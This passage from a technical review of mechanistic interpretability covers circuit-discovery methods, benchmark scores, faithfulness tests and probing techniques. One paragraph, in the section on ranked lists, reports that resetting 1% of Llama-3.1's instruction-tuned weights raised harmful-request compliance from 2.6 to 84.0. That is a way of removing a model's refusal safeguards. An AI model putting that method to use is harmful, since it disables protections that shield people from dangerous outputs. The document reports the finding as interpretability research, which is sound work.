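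The estimate assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate from the corrupted activation to the clean one. This assumption often fails for attention. Suppose an earlier component outputs a number s, and a later head puts a share 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of its attention on the correct name. The logit difference is four times that share. On the corrupted prompt, s = −4, so the share is 0.018 and the logit difference is 0.07. On the clean prompt, s = 4, so the share is 0.982 and the logit difference is 3.93. Patching s therefore has a true effect of 3.86.

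At s = −4, though, the attention is saturated. It is so close to zero that a small change in s has little effect, and the gradient is only 0.071. Since s changes by 8, attribution patching estimates an effect of 8 × 0.071 = 0.57, about a seventh of the true value. It can also overestimate the effect. At s = 0, where the curve is steepest, the gradient is 1 and the same calculation would give 8.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured such errors by comparing the estimates with exact patching. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 18% of the range of true effects for GPT-2 on the name task, but 69% for Pythia-410M on factual prompts. In the name task, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one layer-4 head by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who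 kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and found that the curvature at the patched component was a poor guide to it. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local value and almost uncorrelated with it. Their correction adds the curvature of the whole network along the direction of the patch:

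effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure. In the attention example, the new term adds 2.18, which raises the estimate from 0.57 to 2.74. On GPT-2's name task, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps, each with its own correction, reduced it to 3%. A single correction can overshoot, and for Pythia-410M on the name task it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18%. On factual prompts the improvement was slight, and Pythia-410M's error was 64% even with five steps.

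### Integrated gradients, relevance patching and learned masks

Integrated gradients, an older method for handling saturation, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the attention example, the gradients at five evenly spaced points, s = −2.4, −0.8, 0.8, 2.4 and 4, are 0.31, 0.86, 0.86, 0.31 and 0.07. Their average is 0.478, so the estimate is 8 × 0.478 = 3.83, close to the true 3.86.

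Two versions are common for circuits. One blends the two prompts' input embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and runs the network on the blend to get every later activation. The other blends the activations directly and repeats this for each layer. With five blend ratios and twelve layers, the first needs about 5 runs and the second about 60.

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) sets out these rules. In a normalisation step, RelP treats the divisor as a constant. At a neuron's activation function, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For example, with the common activation function GELU, an input of 1 gives an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08, so RelP uses 0.84 instead of 1.08. The rules are meant to divide credit for the output among the components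 while keeping the total the same from layer to layer.

RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so credit passes back through the values a head copies but not through its queries or keys. This avoids the saturated gradient in the attention example by ignoring that route, so the component supplying s would receive an estimate of zero. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads work through the name mover heads' queries, so RelP would leave out their main effect. Arora and colleagues also test a variant that restores the ordinary gradient through queries and keys.

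Learned masks don't estimate separate effects at all. Each edge or component gets a number α between 0 and 1, and during a run the model uses

α × (its own activation) + (1 − α) × (its activation on the other prompt)

Gradient descent then adjusts all the values of α together to preserve the model's output, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards zero. Because the method tests components in combination, it can find pairs that matter only jointly. But the researcher has to choose the strength of the penalty and usually train a new mask for each size of circuit.

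The table compares the computation required. The figures are for one pair of prompts, except in the last row, which covers a whole training run.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | About one per edge | None |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Second-order correction | 1 per component corrected | 2 per component corrected |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, 5 points | About 5 | About 5 |
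| Integrated gradients over activations, 5 points, 12 layers | About 60 | About 60 |
| RelP | 2 | 1, with altered rules |
| Learned mask | Thousands | Thousands |

These differences determine which methods are feasible on larger models. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients, computed separately for each head at ten points, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. Their single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. They also suggest correcting only the components whose curvature term is large relative to the first estimate. On GPT-2's name task, this gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation.

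### The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Papers introducing these methods used different tasks, prompts and scores, so their claims were hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides a common test. It has two tracks, one for evaluating circuits and one for evaluating methods that locate causal variables inside activations. The circuit track has four tasks: the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each used only on tasks it can do reasonably well.

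The benchmark defines faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A circuit no better than the fully ablated model scores 0 and one that matches the full model scores 1. Ablated components take their values from a fixed counterfactual prompt, which in the name task replaces the second "John" with a third name.

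The value of f depends heavily on how many edges the researcher keeps, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot f against the share of edges kept. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), and zero is best. For example, if edges are ranked at random, f stays near 0 until the circuit contains half of the edges, then rises to 1 as the rest are added. The CPR is therefore ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, and the CMD is 0.75.

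CPR suits a search for parts that help with the task, while CMD suits an attempt to reproduce everything the model does. For example, a circuit that leaves out the negative name mover heads can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Its f then exceeds 1, which raises the CPR but makes the CMD worse.

The table shows results for the name task in two models. The last column comes from a separate model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit. This column gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge in that circuit above a random edge outside it.

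| Method | GPT-2: CPR | GPT-2: CMD | Qwen-2.5: CPR | Qwen-2.5: CMD | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
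| Learned mask | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average on both scores. Its margin over plain attribution patching was often large on CPR, such as 3.20 against 1.29 for Gemma-2 on the name task, but often small on CMD, where plain attribution patching sometimes did better. For Llama-3.1 on the harder ARC questions, plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for integrated gradients over inputs and 0.37 for integrated gradients over activations. Circuits found by scoring whole components instead of edges did poorly, because the benchmark counts each included node as all of its outgoing edges.

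Exact patching has the most surprising results in the table. It computes the effects that the other methods only approximate, and it was the best method on GPT-2's name task, but it did badly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons for the poor results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the learned mask considers edges together and still did not come first.

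### Ensembles and Matryoshka attribution

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. One team averaged the scores from existing methods, namely attribution patching, both kinds of integrated gradients, and a learned mask. It initialized the mask with the integrated-gradient scores to speed up training. On the name task, the combination reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 and 1.88 for Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for integrated gradients over inputs. The team reported no results for Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1.

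A second team changed how scored edges are selected. Because an edge may seem to help on some prompts and hurt on others, the team recalculated the scores on repeated random samples of the training prompts and removed edges whose scores had an unstable sign. It also set the share of the circuit that must be helpful edges, and replaced the usual greedy selection with an exact optimisation. These changes raised Llama-3.1's CPR on the name task from 2.08 to 2.39. But Gemma-2's fell slightly, from 3.20 to 3.01, and on multiple-choice questions Llama-3.1's CMD worsened from 0.14 to 0.45. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CPR on the name task was 2.24 for GPT-2 but only 0.35 for Qwen-2.5.

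The smaller gains are uncertain because the entries and baselines may have been scored on different test sets. The competition scored its entries on a private set, but the baseline figures listed beside them match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public set. On the private set, integrated gradients over inputs scored 1.89 for GPT-2, and exact patching scored 2.39, almost as high as the winning combination.

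Arora and colleagues reported a much larger gain in September 2026. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, is a learned mask that covers every circuit size at once, and its name comes from the Russian nesting dolls. Each component H has a learned score s_H. At every training step the algorithm draws a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and sets

α_H = σ(s_H + c_k), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

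The constant c_k shifts all the scores by the same amount so that the mask values add up to k. With three components scoring 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every component's value rises with the budget, so small circuits nest inside larger ones. Training raises the scores of components that help most across budgets. This produces a single ranking that a researcher can cut at any size without tuning a sparsity penalty.

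Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first training step gives, on average, the integrated gradients of the components, centred around their mean and with the middle of the path weighted most heavily. Further training accounts for how components act together. Ranking components took 500 training examples and ranking edges took 5,000, with one backward pass per example. Older learned masks took about 50 times as much computation to cover all the benchmark's circuit sizes.

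Matryoshka attribution reportedly scored an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. This means that its circuits typically produced a logit difference in favour of the right answer several times as large as the full model's. Training maximised this difference, and the method evidently became very good at leaving out components that lower it. It therefore succeeds at finding helpful parts, but its circuits are far from faithful in Wang and colleagues' sense, which also counts exceeding the model's performance as an error.

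Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. Values of f far above 1 at some sizes can hide poor values at others. Half of the score also comes from circuits that contain more than half of the edges and are therefore not small. They propose another measure, compactness, based on how often the circuit still scores the right answer above the alternative, with much more weight on small circuits. On compactness, Matryoshka attribution was either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on the kind of component. Its advantage over earlier methods is therefore much smaller if the goal is a short list of components.

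### From a ranked list to an explanation

All of these methods rank components or edges, and the rankings differ most for MLP layers. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient-based methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did but ranked MLP layers very differently. Wang and colleagues' circuit can't be used to settle such disagreements, because it doesn't explain the MLPs.

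A ranking of components can be useful before anyone knows how those components work. Arora and colleagues used their method to rank the weights that differ between Llama-3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version, which refuses harmful requests. They then reset the top-ranked 1% of weights to their values before instruction tuning. The model's score for complying with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. The experiment located weights on which refusal depends, but it did not explain how the model uses them to recognise a harmful request.

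For the name task, Wang and colleagues filled this gap with separate experiments on each class of head. For example, they tested the duplicate token heads on random tokens and found that the heads still attended to earlier copies of the current token. They did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

Language models can now write such descriptions, but a well-known circuit is a poor test of whether they have analysed anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the name-task circuit, which includes the main classes of heads and individual heads that GPT-5 attributes to published work. The description credits the circuit to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the logit of the repeated name, whereas path patching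 showed that they redirect the name mover heads' attention.

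## How far can a discovered circuit be trusted?

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on the name task. This score would justify calling those heads the model's mechanism for the task only if it doesn't depend heavily on how the researchers ran the test and no very different set of components scores equally well, but both conditions are doubtful.

### How the ablation changes the score

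In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the name-task circuit with small changes to the original procedure.

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated whole heads, although they also specified which heads feed into which. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores tended to fall when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or ignored the token positions at which each head is supposed to act. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

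The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first, as in the original test, gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Calculating percentages first also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. An average near 100% can also hide large errors in both directions. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

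To test whether the choice of ablation affects which circuit is correct, Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that researchers know the true algorithm. One such program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Resample ablation leaves that information unchanged, so the edge seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and the model fails. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits with resample ablation but judged the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires. Once Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and made every method work on edges, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

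The type of ablation helps define the task a circuit is tested on. In the name task, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to both identify that the answer should be a name and select the right name, whereas with mean ablation it only has to select the right name.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this with three strict statistical tests:

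- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** with the circuit ablated, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an irrelevant edge.

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges. To get them, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times per circuit. They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. These four include the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

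| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed in the main results |
| Name task | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-Than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful, because the paper's appendix lists it as a failure and reports that fewer than half of its edges matter more than random edges. A pass on equivalence or independence is also weak evidence, since it means only that the test did not detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

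The failures don't make the circuits arbitrary. The name-task circuit did better than the full model on only 24% of prompts, but it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. They also found that replacing either circuit's activations with values from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing the entire model's, so the damage from removing a circuit is not enough by itself to measure the circuit's quality well.

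Later work has dealt with some of these problems. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tested every search method with the same kind of ablation, but did not establish that this ablation was the right one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traced some of the instability to differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, on the name and Greater-Than tasks, importance scores varied from prompt to prompt even when computed exactly. A search that averages such scores over a limited sample and then applies a cutoff can easily select different edges on another sample, although a core set of edges may stay the same.

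The search method also affects how much discovered circuits vary. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduced a method called CEAP and tested it on repeated fresh samples of prompts. Its circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and were similarly faithful. But even if a search always returns the same circuit, that circuit may be one of many that would work.

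### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

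They first looked for circuits and then for algorithms that the circuits might implement. They ran every subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. For example, a neuron might output 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If only 0 counts as "off", the neuron computes OR. If 0 and 1 both count as "off", it computes AND. A labelling is valid only if the later neurons can be labelled consistently with it. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

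Méloux and colleagues then worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "(A or B) but not (A and B)" and "(A but not B) or (B but not A)". They took two candidates and searched for neurons that might hold each one's intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, setting an intermediate value to what it would be on another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 distinct matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

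The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason there are so many. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

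These totals partly reflect a permissive standard. XOR has only four basic inputs, and a circuit qualified if it gave the right outputs by itself. It did not have to meet Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which requires a circuit to respond as the full network does when components are removed. Méloux and colleagues agree that stricter criteria could help, though they found that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also question whether uniqueness is always necessary. Any explanation that predicts the effects of interventions may be enough for someone who wants to control a network, but finding out which algorithm it runs requires a way to choose between explanations.

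### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

GPT-2 cannot be searched exhaustively, but finding two good circuits for the same task is enough to show that the task's circuit isn't unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a mask to find one circuit for the name task, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, about twice the overlap expected between random selections of those sizes. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt.

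Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's computation is spread over many partly redundant mechanisms. They distinguish this redundancy from that of the backup heads Wang and colleagues found, because each of their circuits works without the researchers first disabling the other. Even for a circuit with only three edges, they could find good alternatives after excluding any one edge.

It is less clear that the intact model uses each circuit. Removing the first circuit and keeping every other edge reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. The remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, so the second circuit must depend either on the 96 shared edges or on having the rest of the network switched off. In the latter case, the search may have found a smaller network that can do the task rather than one that GPT-2 normally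 uses. Choosing the right name every time is also a weaker standard than faithfulness.

### Different circuits with a shared core

Circuits can also differ because researchers used different inputs to find them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such circuits work differently. Their main task was copying, in which a model given "A B C D … A B C" must continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

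The table gives the average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns show how much accuracy increased when the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those they classed as specific to one condition.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain, own condition | Gain, other conditions |
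|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Frequency had a real but small effect on which edges ACDC selected. Repeating the search within one band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands. The edges supposedly specific to one condition also helped nearly as much on other conditions. However, in every model, the gain from adding these edges equals the whole gap between the common edges and the complete circuit, to two decimal places. They may therefore include some edges that several conditions share. Shared edges would be expected to help on other conditions, so this last result may be weaker than it looks.

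Evidence independent of that comparison also supports a single mechanism. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. Circuits from different searches within a band performed almost equally well on each other's prompts, although in Pythia-1.4B only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches. The core also contained a high proportion of the previous-token and induction heads that earlier research linked to copying.

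Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the final token from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But the copying worked best near the end of the network, where the stream may already contain the answer, so this reveals little about how the model arrived at it.

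Circuits did not always transfer fully between rarer and common tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer tokens had 92.1% accuracy on common ones, but circuits found on common tokens had only 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for common tokens being smaller. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred broadly between frequency bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

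A method that never detects different mechanisms would give the same overall result. To rule this out, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. They selected six models in which direct ablation had shown that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when the difference is this large.

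These results partly answer Méloux and colleagues, who count two circuits as rival explanations whenever their parts differ. If the differing parts can substitute for one another and a shared core produces most of the behaviour, many of the rivals may be versions of one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues still accept that no circuit is unique, and describe ACDC as sampling from a set of equivalent circuits. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not look for circuits that differ as much as possible. They also did not test whether the shared core fits more than one algorithm.

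Their conclusion may also not hold for larger changes in the input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. Only a transfer test could show whether those circuits work differently. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions would look identical.

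### Controls for a circuit claim

A circuit paper should compare its circuit with random circuits of the same size, and how researchers generate those random circuits matters. All 75 copying circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges, but many such sets may not connect the input to the output. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths, which makes the comparison harder to pass. Researchers should also state whether they preserved only the selected edges or every output of the selected components. In Pythia-1.4B, preserving every output raised the accuracy of the common core by 0.85, which made a very incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

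The prompts used to score a circuit should be separate from those used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one set to find circuits, another to choose ACDC's threshold and a third to report results. New sentence structures are a harder test than new samples from the same template, but a low score is informative only if the circuit worked on the original prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a name-task circuit that scored −0.62 on prompts with three people. It had scored only 0.07 on the two-person prompts used to find it, so the third person alone can't explain the low score.

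Using several types of ablation helps show whether a result depends on the replacement values, but researchers need to compare the results directly. On subject–verb agreement, circuits from Pythia-410M had a statistically significant accuracy advantage of 0.019 on their own band under resample ablation, and a non-significant advantage of 0.002 under zero ablation. The two advantages did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.22), and zero ablation had reduced the circuits' accuracy to 0.35, which left little accuracy to compare.

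A network with random weights is another control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. It warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. An untrained network can't do the name task, so a circuit search would have to explain some accidental regularity in its outputs. If the search found a circuit as small and faithful as the one in the trained network, size and faithfulness would be poor evidence that training had produced a mechanism.

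Retraining a model from new random weights tests whether a circuit is specific to one training run. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten transformers, identical except for the random seed, on their two-rule task. Seven learned both rules, and six of those showed the expected division between attention heads and MLPs.

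## What do probes and directions show that a list of components does not?

Wang and colleagues showed which heads in the name task pass on the position of the repeated name, but not what pattern of numbers represents that position. To study such patterns, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations.

### A probe on two neurons

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

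p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight per unit, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the property is present. Training on labelled examples adjusts w and b and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples. The vector w defines a direction, and the probe predicts the property from the activation's projection onto that direction.

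Suppose a layer has two neurons and the property is whether a noun is plural. The activation is (z + 1, z) for a plural noun and (z − 1, z) for a singular one, where z is an unrelated number equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10.

| z | Plural noun | Singular noun |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (6, 5) | (4, 5) |
| −3 | (−2, −3) | (−4, −3) |

The second neuron alone carries no information about the noun, and the best threshold on the first is right only 55% of the time. But the first neuron minus the second is always 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, so a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 classifies every noun correctly. A search that scored neurons one at a time would probably discard both.

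A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other. In the example, this difference of means is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). It gives the second neuron no weight, so it does no better than 55%. The method works better when the unrelated variation is about equally large in every direction.

Class averages also determine whether a linear probe can work. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from activations, proves that a linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess only if the averages differ. A linearly readable property must therefore shift the average of at least one neuron, though perhaps only slightly. A nonlinear probe can work even when the averages are the same. For example, if a property is present when exactly one of two on-off neurons is on, both classes can average (0.5, 0.5), but a small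 network could still tell them apart.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe may learn the task itself. If activations preserve the identity of each word, a probe can learn from its training labels that "dog" is a noun, even if the network doesn't represent nouns as a class.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

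| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one but is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe learned the random version slightly better than the real one (93.0% compared with 92.3%).

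Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

Later researchers disputed how to interpret the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task doesn't resemble natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never changes, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. Selectivity ranked it as the worst of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that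 control accuracy depends only on the probe, since the representation may also contribute.

A good control therefore has to account for the shortcut that a particular probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control shuffled the success labels among states at the same position, so position still predicted success but nothing else about the state did. All 50 probes in the main results did better than their controls. On average, their probability of ranking a successful state above a failed one was higher by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

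### Removing a property

Even a highly selective probe may read information that the network never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what remained. For one direction with unit vector ŵ, the removal is

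h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
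| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any information was removed. It evidently relied on parts of speech. Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions damages the model whichever directions are removed.

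The phrase-boundary result applies to activations at words that BERT could see. When the researchers masked the words, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts from the activations lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% for random removal. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when guessing a hidden word.

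Repeated projection can also destroy unrelated information. In the plural example, removing the probe's direction (1, −1) turns the activation into (z + 0.5, z + 0.5) or (z − 0.5, z − 0.5). A new probe is still right 52.5% of the time. Removing the new probe's direction leaves (0, 0), so z is lost too.

The LEACE method avoids this by making the smallest change that equalises the class averages:

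r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P selects the directions correlated with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example, the formula turns both (z + 1, z) and (z − 1, z) into (z, z), which removes the plural information and preserves z.

To remove coarse parts of speech from BERT's representations, repeated projection took out 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17. Removal seemed to do the most damage at layer 6 with repeated projection, but with LEACE it had little effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. *LEACE* argues that because repeated projection removed hundreds of dimensions, the damage it did is weak evidence about the role of parts of speech.

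LEACE also makes it practical to remove a property from every layer in turn. Removing parts of speech this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 6.9B, the error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Some of that increase probably came from disrupting the model in other ways.

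Many studies remove only the probe's own direction, and Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* why this can mislead. Suppose two neurons both carry the property y, so the activation is (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Removing that neuron disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. The network fails if later layers use the first neuron and is unaffected if they use the second, so neither result shows whether it needs y.

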